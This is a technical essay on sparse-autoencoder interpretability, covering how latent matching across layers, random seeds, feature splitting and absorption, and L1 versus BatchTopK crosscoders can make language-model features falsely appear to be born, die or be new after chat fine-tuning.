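Suppose a model's next layer does nothing, so the activations before and after it are identical. If a researcher trains a dictionary on each side and, on average, 75% of the latents in the first reappear in the second, then the other 25% seem to die. Since the two dictionaries are interchangeable, 25% of the latents in the second seem to be born.

Over several layers, the result depends on which latents are lost. If latent $i$ reappears with probability $p_i$ in each new dictionary, the expected share of $F$ latents present in all of the next $n$ dictionaries is

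$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} p_i^{\,n}$$

If every latent has a probability $p_i = 0.75$ of reappearing at each step, only $0.75^5$, or 24%, are left after five steps. If instead three quarters of the latents always reappear and the rest never do, 75% are left after any number of steps. The average rate is the same in both cases, but the first suggests that the model replaces most of its features, while the second suggests that it keeps three quarters of them permanently.

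The GPT-2 measurements are closer to the second case. If the 52% of latents that are stable always reappear and the 10% that are unstable never do, the other 38% must have an average reappearance rate of 0.6 to give an overall mean of 0.75. Depending on how much the rates vary within that 38%, about 55% to 70% of all latents would be left after five steps. So chance losses in training can make turnover look substantial, but in this setting they wouldn't make almost all latents disappear.

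The researcher could also compare the first dictionary directly with the sixth. In the unchanged model, 75% of latents would still have a match whatever the distribution, because each latent has to reappear only once. In a real model, direct comparison has a drawback, because directions drift over several layers.

### Why the GPT-2 counts cannot be corrected by subtraction

Subtracting the 25% from the deaths that Balcells and colleagues counted would not be valid, because the two figures use different rules for matching latents. One requires only that activations correlate at 0.95, and the other requires only that directions have a cosine of 0.7. Latents with nearly the same direction can fail the correlation test because their encoders differ, and latents that always fire together can fail the cosine test because their directions differ.

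The matching rule strongly affects how many latents seem to disappear. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same GPT-2 dictionaries but counted a match whenever two decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.3. Under this rule, 86.8% of latents had no close match between the first two layers, but only 16% had none between the second and third, and 60 to 70% persisted at later steps. When latents were matched by correlation instead, most of those in the later layers seemed to disappear.

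Some of the turnover between the first two layers may also come from features changing direction rather than disappearing. Cho and colleagues found that the main directions of these two layers' dictionaries barely overlap. Yet the latent for "panic" continues from the first layer to the second with a correlation of 0.97.

The SAEs also differ in kind. The GPT-2 dictionaries with the high death counts use ReLU and an L1 penalty, while the average of 0.75 comes from SAEs that keep the $k$ largest activations. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on the same layer, 81% of latents were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, though these SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. Training noise may therefore account for much less than 25% of the deaths in the older GPT-2 study when latents are compared by direction, but it could account for more when they are compared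 by correlation, because the correlation threshold is so strict.

The pattern across layers is also evidence against training noise as the explanation. In GPT-2, the unstable share fell with depth, from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10, while the death counts rose. Training noise therefore doesn't explain why so many more latents seem to vanish in the later layers, unless noise in the activations behaves differently from noise in the directions.

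A proper correction would require applying the same matching rule to two dictionaries from the same layer and then to two from neighbouring layers. If 25% of latents failed to match in the first comparison and 40% in the second, changes in the model would have to explain only about 15 percentage points. This estimate would be approximate, since the same feature may be easier to find at one layer than at the next.

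Gerasimov and colleagues come closest to this design. They matched latents at a cosine of 0.7 both within and between layers, and found that stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match at the next layer. Many latents that appear to die between layers would therefore also be lost by retraining at the same layer. Some of these deaths may still be real, because stability and persistence could go together for reasons unrelated to training noise. For example, a feature that strongly affects the model's predictions may be both easy for an SAE to find and useful to many layers.

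The size of the floor also depends heavily on the training recipe:

- Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a consistency of 0.80 for SAEs that keep the $k$ largest activations, by choosing the architecture carefully. Their measure is an average similarity between matched latents, so it doesn't mean that 80% of latents were shared.
- Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, started from a much worse position in Pythia-70M, where fewer than 2% of latents met the strict rule that requires encoder and decoder to agree. A small penalty on the squared weights raised this to about 35% of the latents still in use. But the penalty also killed about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one SAE. In absolute numbers, that is roughly 600 shared latents instead of at most 330.

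Because the range is so wide, a low match rate between layers is weak evidence by itself that features appear or disappear. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* shows why this matters outside language models.

A 2026 study of models trained on single-cell gene activity calls their latents "overwhelmingly layer-specific" because only 2 to 3% at any layer match one at the adjacent layer. This conclusion follows only if latents from dictionaries trained separately on the same layer match far more often.

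### Matching after training

Several methods try to connect separate dictionaries after training. *Mechanistic Permutability*, which reorders one dictionary to match the other, also corrects for differences in scale. The SAEs it uses, from Google's Gemma Scope collection, have a threshold $\theta_j$ for each latent, and these thresholds rise with depth as the residual stream grows. The method multiplies each decoder direction by its threshold and divides the encoder weights by it:

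$$d_j' = \theta_j\, d_j, \qquad w_j' = \frac{w_j}{\theta_j}, \qquad b_j' = \frac{b_j}{\theta_j}$$

Resetting the threshold to 1 leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the length of each direction reflect the size of real activations. After this step, a language model that compared the labels of matched latents judged more pairs to have the same meaning.

In Gemma-2-2B, matched latents kept similar meanings for about five layers when matching started at layer 10, 12 or 20. Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning. The study attributes this mainly to uneven sparsity. On average, 141 latents were active per token in the layer 2 dictionary, 59 in layer 3 and 125 in layer 4. With one-to-one matching, at least 82 of the 141 latents active on a typical token at layer 2 therefore have no active partner at layer 3, even if the model changes nothing. Dictionaries with more even sparsity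 gave better results, so some of the turnover in early layers came from the dictionaries' settings.

The study also compared direct matching between distant layers with a chain of matches between neighbours. The chain worked for nearby layers but got worse with distance, more so than direct matching. The unchanged model above would show the same pattern, because a chain breaks whenever any dictionary along it lacks the latent.

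These results may be too favourable. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, and they suspect that the good matches depend on this. Latents with the same number matched poorly before the reordering, so the shared seed didn't simply keep each latent in its place. But similar starting weights could still have led neighbouring dictionaries to similar solutions. The same doubt applies to Cho and colleagues' finding that fewer than 5% of latents lack a match at later steps in Gemma-2-2B.

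Flow graphs add evidence about where a new latent comes from. For each latent in a layer's residual-stream dictionary, *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* finds the most similar decoder direction in each of three other dictionaries, for the previous residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. Several latents may share a predecessor. A latent that resembles only one in the previous residual stream was probably carried over. If it also resembles one in the attention or MLP output, the layer probably processed it. If it resembles one only in the attention or MLP output, it may be newborn, and if it resembles none, its origin is unexplained.

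This makes a birth more credible, because a second dictionary contains the direction at the place where the model would have written it. The study also tested the links by removing a predecessor and checking whether the later latent switched off. Removing the most similar predecessor worked much more often than removing one picked at random from the five most similar, though for attention and MLP predecessors the two choices worked about equally well. A false birth is still possible if the previous dictionary lacks a feature and the MLP amplifies that feature by writing another copy, because the graph will then label an old feature as newborn.

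Both methods compare directions, so drift limits them. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) argue in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* that comparing decoder directions works well only between neighbouring layers, so they compare the contexts in which latents fire. For each latent, they take the tokens where it is most active and weight them by activation. They represent both latents' tokens by the model's states at one common layer, then calculate the Wasserstein distance between the two sets, which is how far the weight of one would have to move to turn it into the other. The distance is small if the two latents fire in similar contexts, even on different tokens.

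The method can follow a feature whose direction has changed completely, and it matched latents more accurately than methods based on decoder directions. But two different features that occur in the same contexts will also look close. Like one-to-one matching, the method needs a cutoff to reject poor matches. No matching method can recover a latent that the other dictionary never learned.

### Matches that differ in function

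A false match can also hide a real death. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested matched latents from retrained SAEs in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution at one layer, recorded how the model's output changed, and did the same with its match. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

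Both dictionaries in each pair came from the same layer. A researcher who counted a latent as surviving only if it was interchangeable in this sense would therefore report that 30 to 88% of latents had died, even though the model had not changed.

Li also gives a formula that explains why similar directions aren't enough. The relative squared difference between what two latents add at the layer itself is

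$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine of their decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine of their activations over all tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their activation sizes. Whatever the value of $r$, this can't fall to a quarter unless $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. A pair with a cosine of 0.7, which the seed studies count as a match, leaves a difference of at least 0.51 even if the two latents fire on exactly the same tokens. The same-layer match rates of 30%, 42% and 75% are thus generous if the aim is to find latents that do the same thing.

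### Several dictionaries per layer

Training more than one dictionary at each layer makes false births and deaths less likely. If a latent reappears with probability $p$, the chance that $m$ retrained dictionaries all lack it is $(1-p)^m$. At $p = 0.6$, three dictionaries reduce false deaths from 40% to about 6%. At $p = 0.05$, the reduction is only from 95% to 86%, so a latent this unstable would need dozens of dictionaries.

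Gerasimov and colleagues combined dictionaries differently, by pooling the latents of several SAEs, removing near duplicates, and building a new SAE of the usual size from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. Comparing such dictionaries between layers should produce fewer false births and deaths. However, this selection favours latents that training finds reliably, and unstable latents tend to fire less often (on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones). An auditor looking for a rarely mentioned pathogen could therefore lose the relevant latent.

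### What a strong match shows

Matches between separate dictionaries can be trustworthy when they are very close. Cho and colleagues scored pairs of latents from adjacent layers by how far their similarity exceeded that of random pairs, then compared their labels. In GPT-2, label similarity averaged 0.68 for the highest-scoring pairs and 0.16 for the lowest-scoring, compared with 0.61 and 0.32 in Gemma-2-2B.

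The most persistent pairs in GPT-2 were overwhelmingly latents for single names, such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". Names are an easy case because both labels are likely to repeat the same word, and the model can identify a name directly from the token. The model has to assemble a general concept such as "dangerous pathogen" from many words and contexts, and these results are much weaker evidence about whether its latent would keep a close match across layers. For such a concept, a strong match is still good evidence of persistence, but a missing match could come from the model, the matching rule or the random seed.

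## When a feature splits, has the model changed or the dictionary?

Suppose a model has one feature for dangerous pathogens in general and another for smallpox. Their directions, $g$ and $s$, have length 1 and are at right angles. The model's state contains $g$ on a text about Ebola and $g + s$ on a text about smallpox. A faithful dictionary would have one latent for each feature. Across 1,000 tokens about pathogens, 200 of them about smallpox, these latents would activate 1,200 times in total, because both activate on every smallpox token.

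Another dictionary of the same size also reconstructs perfectly, with only 1,000 active latents. Its smallpox latent points along $g + s$, and its general latent stays off whenever the text is about smallpox. As in the earlier smallpox example, an L1 penalty also falls, here from 1,200 to about 1,083. In an SAE that keeps the $k$ largest activations, the change frees one of the $k$ places for something else in the text.

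The general latent now fires on dangerous pathogens except smallpox, which is called absorption. In a full split, the general latent disappears and each pathogen has its own latent, with $g$ mixed into its direction. The model is the same in all these cases, and $g$ is present on every smallpox token, but a monitor that watched only the general latent would miss smallpox.

### The convex-hull condition

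Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition that every optimal dictionary must meet, assuming an L1 penalty and an encoder that always finds the best code. Let $z^{[i]}$ be the list of activations on input $i$, $\mathbb{E}[z]$ their averages over the data, and $\cos\theta_d$ the list of cosines between the direction of latent $d$ and the directions of all latents. Then

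$$-\cos\theta_d \;\in\; \mathrm{conv}\left\{ \frac{z^{[i]}}{\mathbb{E}[z]} - 1 \;:\; z_d^{[i]} = 0 \right\}$$

with the division done entry by entry. The convex hull, conv, is the smallest convex region that contains all the points, and only inputs on which latent $d$ is off contribute points. For a single pair of latents, $d$ and $j$, the region is an interval:

$$\min_{i:\,z_d^{[i]}=0} \frac{z_j^{[i]}}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]} \;\le\; 1-\cos\theta_{dj} \;\le\; \max_{i:\,z_d^{[i]}=0} \frac{z_j^{[i]}}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}$$

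Let $d$ be the faithful general latent and $j$ the smallpox latent. The smallpox latent is off whenever the general latent is off, so both ends of the interval are 0. The condition then requires a cosine of 1, so a hierarchical pair is unstable unless its two latents have the same direction.

This is because tilting the smallpox latent towards $g$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ allows the general latent's activation on smallpox tokens to fall by $\varepsilon$. The smallpox latent's activation rises by only about $\varepsilon^2/2$, so total activation falls. Further tilting keeps reducing the total until the general latent is off on those tokens, which is absorption. The dictionary with the hole meets the condition easily. If smallpox appears on one token in a thousand, always at the same strength, its latent reaches 1,000 times its average while the general latent is off, and $1-\cos\theta$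 is never more than 2.

Dorrell describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". Leaving the smallpox feature out of the dictionary doesn't keep the general latent pure either, because in the theory the general latent must then take in part of the smallpox direction, even if the general and smallpox directions are at right angles in the model.

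Real SAEs seem to satisfy the condition on their own data. Dorrell tested an SAE from layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. When the same SAE processed activations from other layers, violations became more common with distance from layer 8. Violations also appeared on French, German and code, but not on English Wikipedia. Training would remove parent and child latents that fire together, so their absence from a dictionary is weak evidence about whether the model has such a hierarchy. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell could test only pairs and small groups of latents.

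### How equal layers come to look different

Two layers can represent exactly the same features and still have dictionaries that split them differently. Dictionary width is the simplest cause. Suppose there are $n$ equally common pathogens, each with its own specific direction of strength $b$ in addition to the general direction of strength 1. If only one latent may be active per pathogen token, a dictionary can use one shared latent or $n$ narrow ones. The shared latent leaves a squared error of $b^2(1-1/n)$ on each of these tokens, and the narrow latents leave none. If pathogens make up a share $p$ of all tokens, every additional latent therefore saves

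$$\frac{p\,b^2(1-1/n)}{n-1} = \frac{p\,b^2}{n}$$

The split is worthwhile if this is more than the latent would save elsewhere. In a wide dictionary, the latent would save less elsewhere because the common features already have latents. A researcher who gives deeper layers larger dictionaries, as *GPT and Prejudice* did, could therefore see "dangerous pathogen" split with depth even if the model represents it the same way in every layer.

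The formula also shows how a small change in the model can look like a large one. If $b$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 between two layers, the saving doubles, and one latent may be replaced by four, even though every specific direction was already present at the earlier layer.

The number of latents allowed to be active at once also matters. When few can be active, training favors combining the general and the specific feature in one latent, but when more can be active, each feature can have its own. In the early layers of Gemma-2-2B, where the dictionaries' sparsity is so uneven, this effect alone could produce a split.

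The last cause is how reliably the features occur together. Say that a share $c$ of smallpox tokens also contain the general feature, and that each active latent adds $\mu$ to the loss. Absorption saves $\mu c$ per smallpox token on average. On the remaining tokens, which contain only $s$, the mixed latent leaves half of the squared length unexplained. So absorption pays when

$$\mu c > \frac{1-c}{2}$$

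At $\mu = 0.02$, it is worthwhile if the features co-occur 99% of the time but not if they co-occur 90% of the time. If one layer had the first rate and the other had the second, the layers would differ only slightly in when the features are active, but the dictionaries would show a hole at one layer and none at the other.

### What survives in wider dictionaries

Splitting has no natural stopping point under an L1 penalty. If two latents together reconstruct an input, a third latent pointing in that input's direction can reconstruct it with less total activation. Dorrell shows that with unlimited width, an optimal dictionary can have a separate latent for every datapoint.

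Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume the model builds its representations from a fixed set of sparse features, and that the dictionary allows the right number of active latents. They prove that larger dictionaries then recover more and more of the true features, starting with the most common, and that large enough ones recover when both parents and children are active. The two results are compatible because an L1 penalty always rewards a lower total activation, whereas an SAE that keeps the $k$ largest activations gains nothing by using fewer than $k$.

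They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. When they compared activations instead of directions, 60% matched for one model and 66% for the other.

Latents with matching directions can, however, fire on different inputs. One of their examples is a latent for words that begin with "a". In the smallest SAE, it fired on at least 88% of the words in each of four subgroups: "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent had nearly the same direction but fired on only 24% of the "ab" words, because a narrower latent fired on the others instead. In the SAE with 131,072 latents, the general latent was back and fired on 95% of the "ab" words. We would conclude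 that this latent persisted throughout if we compared directions, but that it vanished and returned if we compared activations.

The general latent may have returned in the two largest SAEs because they allowed more active latents, rather than because they were wider. They allowed 128 per text, while the SAEs with up to 4,096 latents allowed 32. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the higher limit too, the general latent no longer disappeared at middle widths. They suggest that too strict a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting. If this also holds in the residual stream, which they did not test, a researcher who finds a split should first allow more active latents and see whether the general one returns.

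Training even a large dictionary doesn't determine a unique direction for each feature in a hierarchy. If smallpox never appears without the general feature, a dictionary can subtract some of $g$ from the smallpox direction and activate the general latent more strongly on smallpox texts. Both latents still fire on the same tokens as before. A smallpox latent may therefore seem to change direction between two layers that represent smallpox identically.

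### General latents early, specific ones late

Balcells and colleagues noticed latents in GPT-2 that seemed to specialise with depth. One at layer 2 fires on the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related one at layer 4 fires on it only in court cases. Similarly, a latent for "special" at layer 5 leads to one at layer 7 for "Special" in the title of a law enforcement official. Dictionary width can't explain this, because these dictionaries all have the same width.

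There is good reason to expect real specialisation, because the word "evidence" is the same in a court report and a physics paper, and the model can distinguish the two uses only after attention has brought in context. But some general latents led to several later ones that fired in mutually exclusive contexts. Dorrell's theory predicts the same pattern when a dictionary splits a feature that hasn't changed. Balcells and colleagues linked the latents by correlation and related measures, but correlation only weakly predicted how deleting earlier latents affected later ones. They say they have no theory of how specialisation occurs.

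Further tests on the same model could separate the explanations:

| Test | Only the dictionary split | The model specialised |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe at layers 2 and 4 to tell court evidence from other evidence | It works about equally well at both | It works much better at layer 4 |
| Train wider dictionaries at layer 2, from several random starts | Some contain a latent for court evidence | None do |
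| Remove what the layers in between add to the word "evidence" | The layer 4 latent still picks out court cases | It no longer does |

The probe is more informative here than in many layer comparisons because both classes contain the same word. The second test is decisive only if it finds a court latent, because dictionary training can miss a feature that the model represents.

Researchers also need a matching rule that recognises a split. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, calculate that if a narrow latent takes over a share $q$ of the general latent's total squared activation in a clean split, the similarity between their activations is $\sqrt{q}$. With four equal parts that is 0.5, so a rule that requires a correlation of 0.95 would report that one latent disappeared and four unrelated ones appeared. They instead treat squared activation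 as a mass to be moved from the latents in one dictionary to those in the other at the lowest total transport cost. In their idealised models, a split sends all of the general latent's mass to the narrow ones, while absorption sends only the part from inputs on which the general latent no longer fires. They compare dictionaries trained at the same place in a model, but the activation-based version of their method doesn't require the directions to be comparable, so it could in principle also match latents between two layers.

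### Dictionaries designed to split less

Matryoshka SAEs attack the problem through the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, require the first few latents to reconstruct the input alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert h - b_{\mathrm{out}} - \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j \Big\rVert_2^2$$

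The sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ ranged from 2,048 to 65,536 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Suppose the first group contains the general pathogen latent but not the smallpox latent. If the general latent doesn't fire on smallpox texts, the first group's reconstruction of those texts will be missing $g$.

In a test on the first letters of words, with an average of 40 active latents, absorption fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and the SAE needed one latent per letter instead of three. The reconstruction explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for an ordinary SAE. However, the latents in the early groups learn whatever reduces the error most. A general concept as rare as dangerous pathogens might end up in the last group alongside its own special cases, where the loss does not prevent them from absorbing it.

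Tree-structured SAEs impose a hierarchy by letting a child latent fire only if its parent does. On GPT-2, *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) found about as little splitting and absorption with this method as with Matryoshka SAEs, though many latents were dead. The paper also shows that two latents firing together doesn't prove a hierarchy, since a latent for expressions of time was weakly active wherever another latent fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The method therefore also requires the directions of both latents to align with a probe for the narrower concept. In the same comparison, SAEs that choose latents by matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but more splitting and absorption than ordinary SAEs, so better reconstruction doesn't solve the problem.

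In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve GPT-2's output probabilities instead of reconstructing its activations. These end-to-end SAEs needed about 28 active latents per token to preserve the model's performance as well as an ordinary SAE did with 69. The latents' directions were also less tightly clustered, which suggests less splitting but doesn't measure it directly. If the difference between two pathogens hardly affects the model's output on the training text, this training does little to make the SAE represent it, and a safety audit could miss it.

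*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) describes a fourth design, which it also calls "joint training", but here the term means training an SAE together with a second, much smaller SAE on the same layer. The smaller SAE is trained to reconstruct the main SAE's decoder directions from a few shared parts, and the main SAE is penalized where this is easy. At layer 20 of GPT-2 large, the average co-occurrence between latents fell by 7.5%, while the reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. The penalty is meant to split latents that mix meanings. For example, one latent for "too" became one for "excessively" and one for "also". This split improves the dictionary, but it would still look like a change in the model if only one of two layers had such a dictionary.

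### Does joint training across layers remove splits?

A crosscoder removes some causes of false differences. All layers share one width, one limit on active latents and one set of activations, so a general latent cannot have a hole at layer 7 but not at layer 6. But the loss still includes a sparsity penalty, which *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes as encouraging compression, so the pressure to split remains. If $g$ and $s$ are present at all layers, absorption lowers the penalty on a smallpox token from 2 to 1.41 at each layer, so the general latent will probably have the same hole at all of them.

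Joint training can even spread a real specialisation to layers where it hasn't happened yet. Take a model with eight layers that represents dangerous pathogens throughout but distinguishes smallpox only from layer 5 on. In a faithful crosscoder, a smallpox token activates a general latent of length 1 at eight layers and a smallpox latent of length 1 at four, for a penalty of 12. Alternatively, a single smallpox latent can point along $g$ at layers 1 to 4 and along $g+s$ at layers 5 to 8, with the general latent off. The penalty is then

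$$4 + 4\sqrt{2} \approx 9.7$$

The lower-compute crosscoder has a smallpox latent at layer 1, four layers before the model can represent smallpox. This can happen in an acausal crosscoder but not in a weakly causal one.

Barez and colleagues say that crosscoders distinguish features that persist unchanged from features that later layers modify. In this example, the smallpox latent has exactly the same direction as the general one at layers 1 to 4, and from layer 5 on the cosine between their directions is 0.71. The list of latents doesn't show this change, so a researcher would have to compare the two directions layer by layer to see when the model separates them.

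A crosscoder also does not always describe a persistent feature with one latent. Demou and colleagues argue that standard crosscoders often fail to learn latents that really span layers, partly because nothing constrains how a latent's weights vary across layers. Their alternative builds these weights from a small set of shared patterns and hides random layers from the encoder during training, so a latent that depends on a single layer reconstructs poorly when that layer is hidden. The resulting latents span more layers, but the method does not protect a general latent from being absorbed by a specific one that spans the same layers.

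In a multi-layer SAE, by contrast, the general latent and the smallpox latent are both available at every layer, and the SAE may use the general one at layer 3 and the smallpox one at layer 7. Because both layers share a dictionary, this switch is better evidence that the activations changed than a split between two separate dictionaries would be. But a small rise in the strength of $s$ could also cause the switch by lifting the smallpox latent into the $k$ largest activations, so the probe and the intervention would be needed here too.

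## Can joint training make a shared concept look new?

A crosscoder can also compare two models, which is called model diffing. These are usually a base model, trained only to predict text, and a chat model fine-tuned from it. If the chat model recognises harmful requests, a safety researcher may want to know whether fine-tuning created this concept or the base model already had it. The method and loss are the same as for several layers, except that the crosscoder reads one layer of each model on the same text. Each latent $j$ therefore has two decoder directions, $d_j^{\mathrm{base}}$ and $d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}$.

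Lindsey and colleagues proposed reading the answer from the lengths of these directions. If a latent's direction is long in the chat model and has length zero in the base model, fine-tuning would seem to have added the concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure the difference by

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert,\, \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

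This value is 1 if the latent has no direction in the base model and 0.5 if both directions are equally long. They call a latent chat-only if the value is at least 0.9, which means the base direction is at most a fifth as long as the chat direction. They show that the L1 penalty can cause concepts that both models represent to get this label, through two effects they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

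### Complete shrinkage

Suppose a latent has activation 1 whenever its concept is present, the concept has strength $s$ in one model's activations, and the latent's decoder direction for that model has length $d$. That model then adds

$$(s-d)^2 + \lambda d$$

to the loss. The slope is $-2(s-d)+\lambda$, so the best length is $d = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. The penalty takes the same amount off every direction, however short it already is.

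With $\lambda = 0.3$, a concept of strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model gets lengths of 0.85 and 0. The crosscoder labels it chat-only, and the base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

A concept this weak in the base model would count as chat-only even without the penalty, because a tenth is below the cutoff of a fifth. The penalty changes the label for somewhat stronger concepts. If the strength in the base model is 0.3, the true lengths give $\Delta = 0.85$, which is outside the chat-only range. The penalty shrinks the lengths to 0.85 for the chat model and 0.15 for the base model, which gives $\Delta = 0.91$, inside the range. A researcher would conclude that fine-tuning had created the concept, when it had only made it about three times as strong.

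This happens because the penalty adds up the lengths for the two models. If it used the length of the stacked direction instead, both parts would shrink in proportion, to about 0.86 and 0.26, and their ratio would stay correct. But Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, that this version doesn't produce model-exclusive latents. Adding up the lengths lets an L1 crosscoder isolate differences between models, but it also exaggerates them.

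### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate latents for the two models. Suppose both models represent "this request is harmful" in the same direction and with strength 1, but not always on the same tokens. Both represent it on 100 tokens, only the chat model on another 50, and only the base model on another 10. A faithful crosscoder would have a shared latent, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. Leaving out the factor $\lambda$, the shared latent adds 200 to the penalty, because it has a direction of length 1 in each model, and the other two add 50 and 10, for a total of 260.

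Two latents can give the same reconstruction with the same penalty of 260. A chat-only latent fires on the chat model's 150 tokens, and a base-only latent fires on the base model's 110. This solution frees a latent for something else, so training may favor it when the crosscoder is short of latents. But the base model also represents the concept on two thirds of the tokens where the "chat-only" latent fires.

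A BatchTopK crosscoder should be less prone to both effects. It has no L1 penalty, so nothing pulls a short base direction to zero. Instead, for a batch of $n$ inputs, it ranks activations by their size times the summed lengths of the latent's directions, keeps the top $nk$, and sets the rest to zero. In the decoupling example, the faithful solution needs 160 activations and the other needs 260, so fixing the number of activations favours the faithful one if the dictionary has room for the extra latent.

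### The latent-scaling test

Minder and colleagues devised a test called latent scaling to find out how often these effects occur. It takes the chat direction of a supposedly chat-only latent and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\mathrm{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta\, z_{ij}\, d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} - h_i^{\mathrm{base}} \right\rVert_2^2$$

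Here $z_{ij}$ is the activation of latent $j$ on input $i$. If the latent is either on or off and its direction has length 1, $\beta_j^{\mathrm{base}}$ is the concept's strength in the base model multiplied by the share of the latent's active tokens on which the base model represents the concept. Dividing this by the same quantity for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 if the concept is truly specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both.

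To separate the two effects, Minder and colleagues fit the direction to two parts of the activations. The error ratio uses the part the other latents leave unexplained, which would contain a shrunken concept. The reconstruction ratio uses the part the crosscoder reconstructs, which shows whether other latents represent the concept in the base model. A latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The concept with strength 0.3 in the base model has an error ratio of 0.3, and the decoupled concept has a reconstruction ratio of 100/150, or 0.67, so the test would reject both.

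The main experiment compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B at layer 13. Both crosscoders had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time, and learned from a mixture of web pages and chats. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents chat-only, and the BatchTopK crosscoder only 134. Minder and colleagues counted a label as false if the scaling ratio was above 0.6, and they repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models:

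| Models compared | L1: latents only in the fine-tuned model | Of these, false | BatchTopK: latents only in the fine-tuned model | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma-2-2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
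| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the BatchTopK crosscoder has no false labels only because it labelled no latents. Narrow fine-tuning changes a model less, so the differences are harder to find, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a variant for this case. In the Gemma base and chat models, however, cautious labelling does not fully explain the BatchTopK crosscoder's results. Among its latents with the highest values of $\Delta$, 301 had scaling ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder.

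Minder and colleagues also looked for decoupled pairs directly. In the L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. Such a pair reveals a difference in when the models use the concept, but it would still be wrong to call the concept new.

### Do the chat-only latents affect behaviour?

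Latent scaling only measures whether a direction is present. To test whether chat-only latents matter, Minder and colleagues added a set $S$ of them to the base model's activations:

$$h_S = h^{\mathrm{base}} + \sum_{j\in S} z_j\, d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}$$

They fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare its next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified chat model. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, so it should fall if the added latents capture what fine-tuning changed.

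The test covered 512 conversations and focused on nine tokens near the start of each answer, where the two models differ most. For each crosscoder, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta$ and split them in half. With BatchTopK, the half with higher values reduced the divergence over those nine tokens by 50%, while the other half reduced it by only 6%. With L1, the half with higher values did no better than the other. This may be partly because adding a falsely labelled latent adds a concept that the base activations already contain.

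When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the top half from BatchTopK. Replacing all latents also helped about equally with both crosscoders. So the L1 crosscoder had learned many of the real differences, but its decoder norms did not reliably show which latents represented them. A researcher who already has an L1 crosscoder can use latent scaling to correct its labels without training a new crosscoder.

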